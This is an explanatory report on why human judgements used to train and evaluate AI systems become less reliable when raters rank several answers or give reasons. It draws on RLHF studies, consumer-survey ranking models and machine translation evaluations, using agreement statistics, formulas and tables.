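# Why human feedback on AI outputs becomes less reliable when raters must rank answers or write down their reasons

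## What raters are asked for and how the quality of their answers is measured

Developers of AI systems use human judgements to train a system towards outputs that people prefer and to find out whether one system does better than another. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This takes little effort, but it does not record how much better the chosen answer is or why the person preferred it. Researchers have therefore tried to get more from each task by asking people to rank several answers or write down their reasons. These fuller responses may be less dependable than plain choices. Evidence on this comes from translation testing, consumer research and psychology as well as from AI training. This report uses *rater* for anyone who judges outputs, though the literature also uses annotator, labeller or judge.

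The best-known way to train on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to teach language models to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled several summaries of each post from existing models and sent them in pairs to raters, who chose the better of the two. They used nearly 65,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a number that is higher for summaries raters would probably prefer. They then trained the summarising model by trial and error to produce summaries with a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Raters preferred the summaries of their smaller model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned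 to imitate human summaries.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places RLHF between a stage in which models learn to follow instructions from examples and a newer stage in which they train on tasks with checkable answers. Human preferences matter most for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style.

### The formats

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and a model produces four answers. Answer A tells the user to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, soak the shirt in detergent and wash it. Answer B suggests white vinegar and a normal wash. Answer C contains the same advice as A, after three paragraphs on the chemistry of wine. Answer D recommends a hot tumble dryer, which would set the stain. A rater could respond in any of these formats:

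| Format | What the rater might record | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Binary preference | A is better than B | 2 |
| Graded preference | A is slightly better than B | 8, on an eight-point scale |
| Score | A gets 4 out of 5 | 5 |
| Full ranking | A, C, B, D | 24 |
| Written reason | "A and C give the same steps, but C buries them" | no fixed number |

Lambert's *Preference Data* describes two scales for graded preferences, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that does not allow ties. It notes that developers often reduce the grades to a winner and a loser before training. Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark their confidence on a nine-point scale. A full ranking of four outputs implies a winner in each of six pairs, which is why OpenAI collected rankings for its later model InstructGPT. Scores also imply a winner wherever two of them differ, though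 the same rater's scores and choices between outputs do not always match.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback and argues that training systems should accept more expressive kinds. In the wine example, a developer who saw only that a rater preferred A to C would not know that C's advice was sound and that its only fault was its length.

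### From choices to a reward model

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two hidden quality values into the probability that a rater chooses one output over the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the two values, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability is 50% when the two values are equal and 88% when A's value is higher by 2. It depends only on the difference between the values, so adding the same amount to every value does not change it.

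In training, the reward model supplies the values, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair this means minimising the loss

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen output 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, which leads to a larger correction. The formula can fit inconsistent ratings. When people split 60 to 40 over many comparisons of the same pair, the best-fitting values are close together. But the formula has no separate term for a rater who misread the question or for two groups of raters who want different things, so inconsistency, misreading and disagreement all affect the same difference between the two values.

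### Reliability and validity

Human judgements can be unreliable or invalid. A judgement is reliable to the degree that another rater, or the same rater on a second attempt, would make the same one. It is valid to the degree that it reflects what the developer cares about. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable, but their choices are no guide to which answer is correct.

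The simplest measure of reliability is agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all binary choices, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs and each picks the first output half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. If each picks the first output 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16.

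Agreement also gives a rough estimate of how often each rater is right. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that each rater finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, and p is about 84%. The weakest assumption is independence, because if raters share a preference for long answers, they will make the same mistakes and the estimate will be too high.

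We can check this arithmetic against the summarisation data. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, which implies that each was about 83% accurate. A majority vote of three such raters should then agree with an equally accurate fourth person about 78% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues pooled three raters' choices, agreement with the researchers' own judgements rose from 72% to 77%.

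Test-retest consistency, the third measure, is how often the same rater gives the same judgement on a later occasion. It can reveal a problem known to survey researchers since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI feedback also contains these "non-attitudes", along with preferences that raters form on the spot from whatever stands out. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, they found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, though this is an extreme case and a greeting gives raters little to have an opinion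 about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are often stable when one answer is clearly better than the other.

Having raters repeat a judgement cannot show whether it is valid, meaning that it measures what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may consistently take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. To find the mismatch, a developer has to compare the judgements with an outside standard or ask raters how they understood the task. The outside standard may also be unreliable. OpenAI's raters agreed with its researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

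### How reliable binary preferences are

Any loss of quality from rankings or written reasons has to be measured against binary preferences, which are already noisy. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, though people who have talked a case over no longer judge it independently. The 65% figure matters more for training because, as Lambert notes, preference data works best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

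Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selected two pairs of summaries from the same data that 22 raters had judged. The raters split 11 to 11 on one pair and all chose the same summary on the other. It is doubtful that the first pair has a correct answer. Pairs on which everyone agrees tend to be the easy ones, however, so developers should not necessarily keep only those. When Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons, the set with a spread of agreement levels produced the most accurate model, and the set with the lowest agreement produced clearly the least accurate.

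Agreement also varies with the subject being judged. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of conversations with people with dementia, three raters compared the replies in each of 400 pairs and reached a kappa of 0.52 (in a version for more than two raters). *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56.0% agreement when people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, which is barely better than chance.

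Figures like these are comparable only if the researchers treated ties the same way. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports agreement on a comparison of research ideas in two ways. Two people gave exactly the same answer (first, second or tie) 44.0% of the time and avoided opposite preferences 90.0% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which someone was indifferent, which favours high agreement.

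### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several raters judged each pair of chatbot answers. Raters gave graded preferences in MultiPref and scored each answer from 1 to 5 in HelpSteer2. They diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten kinds, several of which could apply to the same pair.

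| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
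| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference, not rater error. Their selection of pairs somewhat favours that conclusion, because they excluded pairs on which every rater recorded a tie or only a slight preference, where careless or arbitrary choices are most likely. Anyone who examines a disputed pair afterwards can also nearly always find some difference in length or format to explain the split.

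Retesting the same people is a more direct way to separate stable preferences from random variation, since someone with a settled preference should make the same choice again. Few AI datasets include repeated judgments, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes some. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked, with one answer written using personal details and the other without access to them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first marked an answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had marked it "slightly better". The scale allowed ties, so in some of the other 24 cases participants may have moved to a tie rather than reversed their preference.

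With so few cases, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Still, the 68% rate at which raters agreed with themselves is no higher than the agreement between different people in OpenAI's summarisation work. The tasks differ, but if stable differences in taste explained most disagreement, people should agree with themselves much more often than with other people. Descriptive judgements may be slightly more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters who scored how similar two texts were gave exactly the same score on 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on the kind of similarity.

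### Extra information and extra noise

Information theory gives an upper limit on how much information each format can convey. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a binary preference carries at most 1 bit. Four outputs can be ordered in 24 ways, so a full ranking of them carries at most log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits. Errors reduce the actual amount, and a binary preference from a rater who is right 84% of the time carries about 0.37 bits.

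The same applies to rankings, and the loss can be uneven. Suppose a rater always identifies the best of four answers but puts the other three in random order. Identifying the best answer conveys 2 bits, and the remaining 2.58 bits in the ranking are noise. If a developer splits the ranking into its six pairs, the three that contain the best answer are correct and the other three are in random order, but the training data don't distinguish between the two groups.

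Rankings also take longer. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people who classified words as positive or negative. A single label took 4.37 seconds. Picking the most positive or negative of four words and labelling it took 6.5 seconds, and ranking all four and marking where the positive words ended took 17.3 seconds. In simulations, a program needed 1,310 labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings to learn the distinction with 75% accuracy. At the measured speeds, that is about 95 minutes of labelling, 51 of picking or 55 of ranking, so ranking required far fewer tasks than picking but slightly more time. The simulated raters drew their opinion of each word from the same spread of human scores whatever the task, so the simulations could not test whether ranking makes real people less careful.

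Asking raters how strongly they prefer an item can make the resulting ranking less accurate. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) consider two people comparing the same two items, one who strongly prefers the first and one who slightly prefers the second. Their answers cancel out as binary preferences, while graded preferences put the first item ahead. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough raters, a method that adds up the answers recovers the true order more accurately from binary preferences than from graded ones. The proof assumes that the true gap between two items affects only which one a rater prefers. Under this assumption, the reported strength of preference follows the same distribution whether the items are close or far apart, so it adds only noise.

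Whether real raters behave like that has to be tested. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) reports that, in a driving task with artificial rater noise, graded answers clearly beat plain choices when noise was low. With three times the noise, graded answers still did better on two measures, but the difference almost vanished on a third. The October 2026 retest suggests that the grades carry some real information, since strong preferences recurred more often than slight ones. The summarisation work also suggests this, since choices that raters made with low confidence improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but leaving out the low-confidence choices made the model worse.

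## Ranking four to nine answers at once: InstructGPT and what surveys had shown about rankings

In its summarisation work, OpenAI showed raters two summaries at a time. For InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow users' instructions, it asked them to rank four to nine answers to the same request from best to worst. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) say in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they did this for speed. A rater who has read a request and three answers can supply three more comparisons by reading one more answer. Market researchers had used rankings in a similar way since at least 1978, and several studies had found that the lower places in a ranking were less reliable than the top ones.

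### How InstructGPT used rankings

About 40 contractors judged answers to requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's web interface, and to some requests the contractors had written themselves. They first judged each answer alone, scoring it from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to a request, and OpenAI encouraged them to give answers of similar quality the same rank.

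A full ranking of K answers implies a winner in K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties and trained the reward model on the remaining pairs. Their training set covered about 33,000 requests, so it could have contained from 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before they removed ties. The summarisation work had used nearly 65,000 pairs.

For each request, the training procedure minimises the average loss over the pairs:

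loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log P(higher-ranked answer over lower-ranked answer)

P is the Bradley-Terry probability, and the sum covers every pair from that request. Because the formula divides by the number of pairs, every request counts equally, whether the rater ordered four answers or nine. Without the division, a request with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

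When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all requests into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. It learned peculiarities of the training answers and predicted new comparisons less well. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so shuffling led to eight separate corrections based on the same text. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one request in the same batch, the group of examples used to calculate a single correction. The reward model then predicted unseen comparisons much more accurately. Training also took less computation, because the model processed each of the nine answers only once to cover all 36 pairs.

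The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Raters who chose between pairs of summaries had agreed 72% of the time, so these figures do not suggest that ordering many answers made judgements less reliable. But the tasks differed, and a single average does not show whether raters agreed as often about the two worst answers as about the two best.

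Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on rankings from four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the new contractors' preferences and 72.4% of the preferences of contractors in the training group. The small drop suggests that the contractors mostly ranked answers by shared standards.

### Why 36 pairs are worth less than 36 judgements

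Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. If a rater puts A above C and C above B, then A must be above B, so the third pair adds no information. Nine answers form 36 pairs. Judging each pair separately could produce about 69 billion different patterns of winners, but there are only 362,880 ways to order nine answers. A full ranking of nine therefore carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could carry.

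In a survey of Dutch rail and car travellers, software offered each traveller pairs of train services, drawn from a set of nine, until it could infer the complete order. Bradley and Daly (1992) report in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* that this took only about 13 choices on average, with the order of the other 23 or so pairs inferred from those.

One mistake in a ranking can also affect several pairs. If a rater overlooks an error in one of nine answers and ranks that answer first instead of last, eight pairs are wrong. If the rater misunderstands the request, all 36 pairs may be wrong. If the rater instead judged 36 pairs from different requests, each mistake would affect only one pair.

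How many pairwise choices a ranking is worth depends on what the developer is short of. Someone who reads eight answers can rank all of them for one request or choose between two answers for each of four requests. The ranking gives up to 15.3 bits of information about one request, while the four choices give at most 4 bits in total, spread across four requests. A reward model has to score answers to requests that weren't in its training data, so covering more requests may be more useful than learning more about each one.

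### A ranking as a series of choices

To test whether lower places are noisier, researchers need to know what rankings would look like if every place were equally noisy. Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, derive the standard formula by supposing that each option has an average value for a person, that a random error is added to it on the day, and that the person orders the options by the totals. If the errors are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the probability of a ranking is the same as for a series of choices. The person picks the best option from the full set, then the best of the rest, and so on. For four answers with values r₁ to r₄, the probability of the order 1, 2, 3, 4 is

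P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄) × e^r₂ / (e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄) × e^r₃ / (e^r₃ + e^r₄)

The last factor is a choice between two answers and is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. A ranking of nine answers therefore becomes eight choices rather than 36 pairs. Economists call the full formula the rank-ordered logit, and market researchers call it the exploded logit because it splits one ranking into several choices. In machine learning it is called the Plackett-Luce model.

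The formula requires that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available and whichever ones the person has already placed. People do not have to work from the top down for it to hold, but a series of choices that starts with the worst option and works upwards gives different probabilities.

Suppose four answers have qualities of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A rater's sensitivity multiplies these values, so a gap of 2 at a sensitivity of 0.5 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at a sensitivity of 1. The table compares a rater whose sensitivity stays at 1 with one whose sensitivity halves at each step, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. Each row after the first is for the case where the earlier choices were right.

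| Choice | Probability of being right by guessing | With equal noise | With sensitivity halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Best of the remaining three | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Better of the last two | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Whole order | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

If every choice is equally noisy, the rater is right most often when choosing between the last two answers, because fewer options remain. Researchers therefore can't compare success rates across steps directly and have to estimate the rater's sensitivity at each step instead. If sensitivity halves at each step, the last choice is only slightly better than a coin toss.

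Averaging over the six pairs partly hides this. In the example, the share of pairs ranked correctly falls from 82% with equal noise to 74% with falling sensitivity. Accuracy in comparing the two best answers falls only from 73% to 72%, while accuracy in comparing the two worst falls from 73% to 61%. InstructGPT's loss function gives all six pairs the same weight.

### Tests on real rankings

The market researchers Chapman and Staelin (1982) were among the first to test rankings with this formula. If it holds, people's first choices alone should give roughly the same estimates as their complete rankings, but with less precision. If people become careless lower in the ranking, the estimates should shrink towards zero as the analyst includes more places, because random ordering makes all the options look equally good. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as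 a consequence of model misspecification*, report that several studies since then have found that estimates change with the number of places used. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, often saw the estimates shrink steadily and proposed a version of the formula with a different noise level for each place.

Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1991) analysed the reliability of preference rankings and found that the weight people gave to particular features also varied with an option's place in the ranking. This is harder to correct than noise, since it suggests that people may judge poor options by different standards from good ones.

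Bradley and Daly measured the noise at each place in rankings made by about 300 Stockholm bus commuters. In interviews at home, each commuter received nine cards, each describing a bus service by its fare and three other features. The commuter arranged the cards along a metre stick, between a card with the best possible combination of features at one end and a card with the worst at the other. Each commuter did this with three sets of cards. The table shows the estimated sensitivity of each successive choice, relative to the choice of the best of the nine.

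| Choice | Service levels | Bus stops | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3rd | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4th | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 6th | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 7th | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 8th | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

By the eighth choice, a difference between two bus services had about a fifth to a quarter of the effect it had on the first. The noise also distorted the estimates of what commuters wanted. Once Bradley and Daly accounted for the noise, clean buses mattered more relative to other features, and signs showing the destination no longer had a detectable effect.

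Lower places are not always this noisy. Allison and Christakis analysed a survey in which 413 physicians ranked eight kinds of life support by how willing they would be to withdraw them. The values estimated from the top four places differed significantly from those estimated from the rest. But their spread, which should shrink if people order the later options carelessly, fell only from 0.810 for the early places to 0.767 for the late ones, a difference Allison and Christakis considered too small to support any conclusion. The physicians knew the treatments professionally and could give equal ranks, which may have helped them rank the later options consistently.

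Averages for each place also mix people who can rank everything with people who can't. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, deal with this by estimating how many options each person can rank. They used data from 91 Dutch people who ranked six gaming platforms, some of which they may not have known well. As Vijfvinkel (2017) explains in *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data*, the model assumes that a person who can rank k out of J options places the top k through the usual series of choices and orders the rest at random, so each order of the rest has probability 1/(J − k)!. A rater who can identify only the best of the four answers in the example would get the whole order right with probability 0.64 × 1/6, or about 0.11.

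The analyst does not know how many options each person can rank, so the model estimates the share of people at each level of ability along with the values of the options. Fok and colleagues report that using complete rankings can substantially bias the estimates when some people cannot rank all the options. Their model avoids that bias and gives more precise estimates than first choices alone, as long as at least some people can rank more than one option.

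However, a lack of ability is hard to distinguish from a difference in taste. Vijfvinkel compared this model with one that lets preferences vary between people, and the two led to contradictory conclusions about whether people differed in ability or preferences. Allison and Christakis also note that a mixture of people with different preferences can look like a change between early and late places in a ranking, even if nobody's judgement changes during the task.

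### Noisy people or the wrong formula

Some of the apparent noise may come from the standard formula, which relies on the extreme-value distribution. Under that distribution, knowing which option came first does not affect the odds between the others. Under most other distributions it does, so an analyst who uses the formula will find that sensitivity falls even if people rank perfectly consistently.

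Yan and Yoo show this with three options whose true values are 2.22, 1.11 and 0. Their simulated people always rank according to their own totals, but the errors in those totals follow a uniform distribution, in which every value within a range is equally likely. The standard formula estimates the top two values at 2.21 and 1.27 from first choices alone, but at 1.85 and 0.88 from complete rankings. An analyst who expected careless ranking would take the lower estimates as confirmation.

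We can calculate the size of the effect at the second choice from their probabilities. Of the rankings that begin with the best option, 44 out of 64 put the second-best next. This implies a gap of 0.79 between the remaining two options, compared with the 1.27 estimated from first choices, so sensitivity appears to fall to 0.62. The result is almost the same when the second-best option comes first, and with normally distributed errors the figure is about 0.66. Bradley and Daly's estimates for the second choice were 0.54, 0.63 and 0.73, so assuming the wrong error distribution could produce a drop of that size without any carelessness. The example has only three options, so we cannot tell from it whether the same explanation would account for a sensitivity of 0.2 at the eighth choice.

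Bradley and Daly checked their method on simulated rankings with equal noise at every place and found no significant fall in sensitivity. But they drew the simulated errors from the extreme-value distribution, the only one for which the formula is correct. The check therefore rules out a fault in their procedure but not Yan and Yoo's explanation.

Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, attribute the poor reputation of rankings to the formula used to analyze them rather than to the mental effort of ranking. They recommend a model with normally distributed errors, which accounts for the options a person has already ranked. Analysts long avoided this model because the calculations were slow, but speed is no longer a serious obstacle.

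### Fatigue, memory, near-ties and indifference

If some of the noise comes from people, tiredness is one likely cause, although it also affects people comparing pairs. In the Dutch train survey, travellers' sensitivity fell as they made more choices. As a fraction of its level in the second and third choices, it was 0.71 by the sixth and seventh, 0.57 by the tenth and eleventh, and 0.33 by the twelfth and thirteenth. A rater who compares pairs all afternoon may therefore do no better than one who ranks.

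Tiredness affects paired comparisons and rankings differently, though. The software showed each traveller the pairs in a random order, so tiredness affected every kind of comparison equally. Allowing for it lowered the estimated value of an hour's travel time only slightly, from 11.60 guilders to 11.24. In a ranking, people who start at the top are always most tired when they reach the options they like least. Even after Bradley and Daly allowed for noise in the bus rankings, separate estimates for each place in the ranking fitted the data significantly better, which tiredness alone would not explain.

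Memory probably matters more in ranking AI answers than in ranking buses. A person can reread a card with four features in a few seconds, but can't remember all of nine answers that each run several paragraphs. InstructGPT's raters scored every answer before ranking, so they could sort by score and reread only the answers with equal scores. However, an error in a score could carry over into the ranking.

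Near-ties should cause the most mistakes in the middle of a ranking. If the quality of nine answers follows a bell curve, the gap between the best two is on average about twice the gap between the fifth and sixth. Mistakes should then become less common towards the bottom, where the gaps widen again. Near-ties do not explain the bus results, because the sensitivity figures already account for how much the services differed.

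Indifference fits the bus results better. A commuter who would never use either of two bad services has little reason to think about which is worse. The same may be true of a rater comparing two answers that both get the facts wrong. But Lambert notes that models can still learn from such a pair if the rater judges it well, because the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one.

### Asking for less than a full order

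A developer can ask raters to make only the judgements they are likely to make well. In best-worst scaling, raters see a small set of options and pick the best and the worst. With four answers, these two choices settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, all but the one between the middle two. Raters also look for the worst answer directly, whereas raters who rank from the top down get to it last.

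The method gives up more as the set grows. For nine answers, the possibilities compare as follows:

| Task | Pairs settled, out of 36 | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 8 | 3.2 bits |
| Pick the best and the worst | 15 | 6.2 bits |
| Put the top three in order | 21 | 9.0 bits |
| Sort into three groups of three | 27 | 10.7 bits |
| Full ranking | 36 | 18.5 bits |

Sorting into groups of fixed size still forces a decision at the boundaries, where the third and fourth answers may be nearly equal. Allowing ties avoids this. Many people evidently do not have a complete order to report. Of the 413 physicians, 203 used at least one tie, and the analysis excluded another 53 people because they considered all the treatments equal or would withdraw none of them.

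Allison and Christakis treat a tie as missing information. They assume that the person prefers one of the tied options and add up the probabilities of all the orders that fit the person's ranking. InstructGPT's practice of dropping tied pairs is simpler but has a similar effect, because the reward model learns nothing from a tie about which of the two answers is better.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey published in August 2026, also describes full rankings as more demanding the longer they get. It lists partial orders as the usual workaround, in which raters mark the best few or worst few outputs, or sort outputs into quality tiers without ranking them within each tier.

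The alternative is to collect full rankings and trust the lower places less. In the example with four answers, an analyst would multiply the qualities by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in the three successive choices. Such weights improved the fit for all three sets of bus cards. But they cannot correct for a change in what people look for, and the analyst has to estimate them from the same rankings.

In *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (1994), a later version of their work, Bradley and Daly advise analysts to use only the first three or four places, estimate the noise separately for each place, and check whether the results change as more places are included. For paired comparisons, they suggest a limit of about ten per person in one experiment. Allison and Christakis, by contrast, would drop the later places only if a test shows that quality declines, since leaving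 out good rankings makes the estimates less precise.

### What laboratories ask for

OpenAI tried several formats in quick succession. In its 2019 work on training language models from human preferences, raters picked the best of four continuations, which spread the time spent reading the prompt over more options. OpenAI then used pairs, and later rankings. Other developers mostly chose pairs. Anthropic's early interface showed the rater two replies at each turn of a conversation, and Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) write in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that most work since Anthropic's and Meta's Llama 2 has trained reward models only on binary comparisons.

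Meta chose pairs for Llama 2 mainly to collect a wider variety of prompts, rather than for accuracy. For Llama 3, it also had raters edit some of the preferred answers, which produced a ranking of three: the edited answer, the chosen one and the rejected one. Raters still had to compare only two outputs, because the edited answer was an improved version of the chosen one and so ranked first.

Limited time and money are also reasons to keep the task simple. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. Data that arrive late lose much of their value, because the model has changed by then. A developer working under these constraints might prefer rankings, which yield many comparisons quickly, or pairs, which need less explanation and cover more requests.

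Companies publish little about their current methods. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect them, and outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI-generated preferences used for the newest models. The public information suggests that comparing pairs is most common. In the usual format, raters grade how strongly they prefer one of two answers. Arena, a public site for comparing models, shows visitors two answers and lets them declare a tie. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures at once and records which one the user selects. According to the August 2026 survey, OpenAssistant Conversations is one of the few public datasets that keep rankings of more than two outputs.

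The most useful experiment would have the same raters rank a set of chatbot answers and, on another occasion, choose between the same answers in pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report no such comparison. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, both by comparing the two answers and by scoring each one separately, but did not ask for full rankings. Neither study can show whether ranking makes judgements of language-model answers less reliable. The evidence that the lower places in a ranking are noisier comes from surveys on other subjects, such as buses.

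## Judging machine translation: from ranking five systems to marking errors

Machine translation provides evidence on how people rank texts, a task closer to AI feedback than ranking bus services. Since 2006, research groups have entered their systems in a yearly evaluation at the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), which became a conference in 2016. The systems translate the same texts, mostly news, and people judge the results. The organisers have changed the judging format several times. In the years they used rankings, they published how often raters agreed with one another and with themselves.

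### Scores against rankings

The early evaluations used two five-point scales. For adequacy, raters compared a translation with a human one, called the reference, and scored how much of the meaning it kept, from none to all. For fluency, they scored how well it read, from incomprehensible to flawless. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) compared these scores with two kinds of ranking. In one, raters ordered up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. In the other, they ordered translations of a highlighted phrase of up to 15 words.

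More than 100 people took part, most of them researchers and volunteers. The software mixed the tasks for each rater and repeated 10% of the items to measure consistency.

| Task | Kappa between raters | Kappa for the same rater | Average time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 0.25 | 0.54 | 26 seconds for both scores |
| Adequacy score | 0.23 | 0.47 | (included above) |
| Ranking sentences | 0.37 | 0.62 | 20 seconds |
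| Ranking phrases | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11 seconds |

Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended replacing the scores with rankings. Part of the gap came from how they counted agreement. If two raters gave the same translation a 3 and a 4, that counted as a disagreement even if both would have ranked the translations in the same order. When they converted the scores into rankings, kappa rose to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy. Ranking sentences directly was still more reliable, but the larger gain came from ranking phrases instead of whole sentences.

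A lack of instructions also hurt the scores. Nobody told raters how many grammatical errors separated a 3 from a 4, so many made up their own rules or used the scale to rank the translations on the screen. The comparison therefore shows that ranking did better than scales used with almost no guidance. It did not include comparing two systems at a time, a method that Vilar, Leusch and colleagues argued for at the same workshop. The research survey *Manual Metrics* reports that with this method, raters agreed more with each other and with their own earlier judgments.

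### Ten years of five-system rankings

WMT chose rankings, and they remained its main format until 2016. For each task, software picked a sentence and five of the competing systems at random. The rater saw the original sentence, the reference translation and the five systems' translations, which were unnamed and in random order. The rater then gave each of the five translations a rank from 1 to 5. The organisers split each ranking into ten pairs and ignored how far apart the ranks were. If a rater put one translation first, three tied in third place and one fourth, the ranking produced seven wins and three ties. A system's final position depended on how many of its pairs it won.

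The table shows average kappa for the pairs taken from these rankings. The averages for 2011 to 2013 leave out Spanish because one Spanish figure for 2012 is based on very little data.

| Year | Between raters | Same rater |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 2010 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 2011 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 2012 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 2013, researchers | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 2013, crowd workers | 0.25 | 0.46 |
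| 2014 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 2015 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 2016 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Agreement did not improve over the decade, although the organisers kept adjusting the procedure. Every year, raters agreed with themselves more than with others, but they were still far from consistent. In 2010, two systems produced identical Czech sentences, and the same rater ranked the two copies 2 and 5 on one occasion and 5 and 4 on another.

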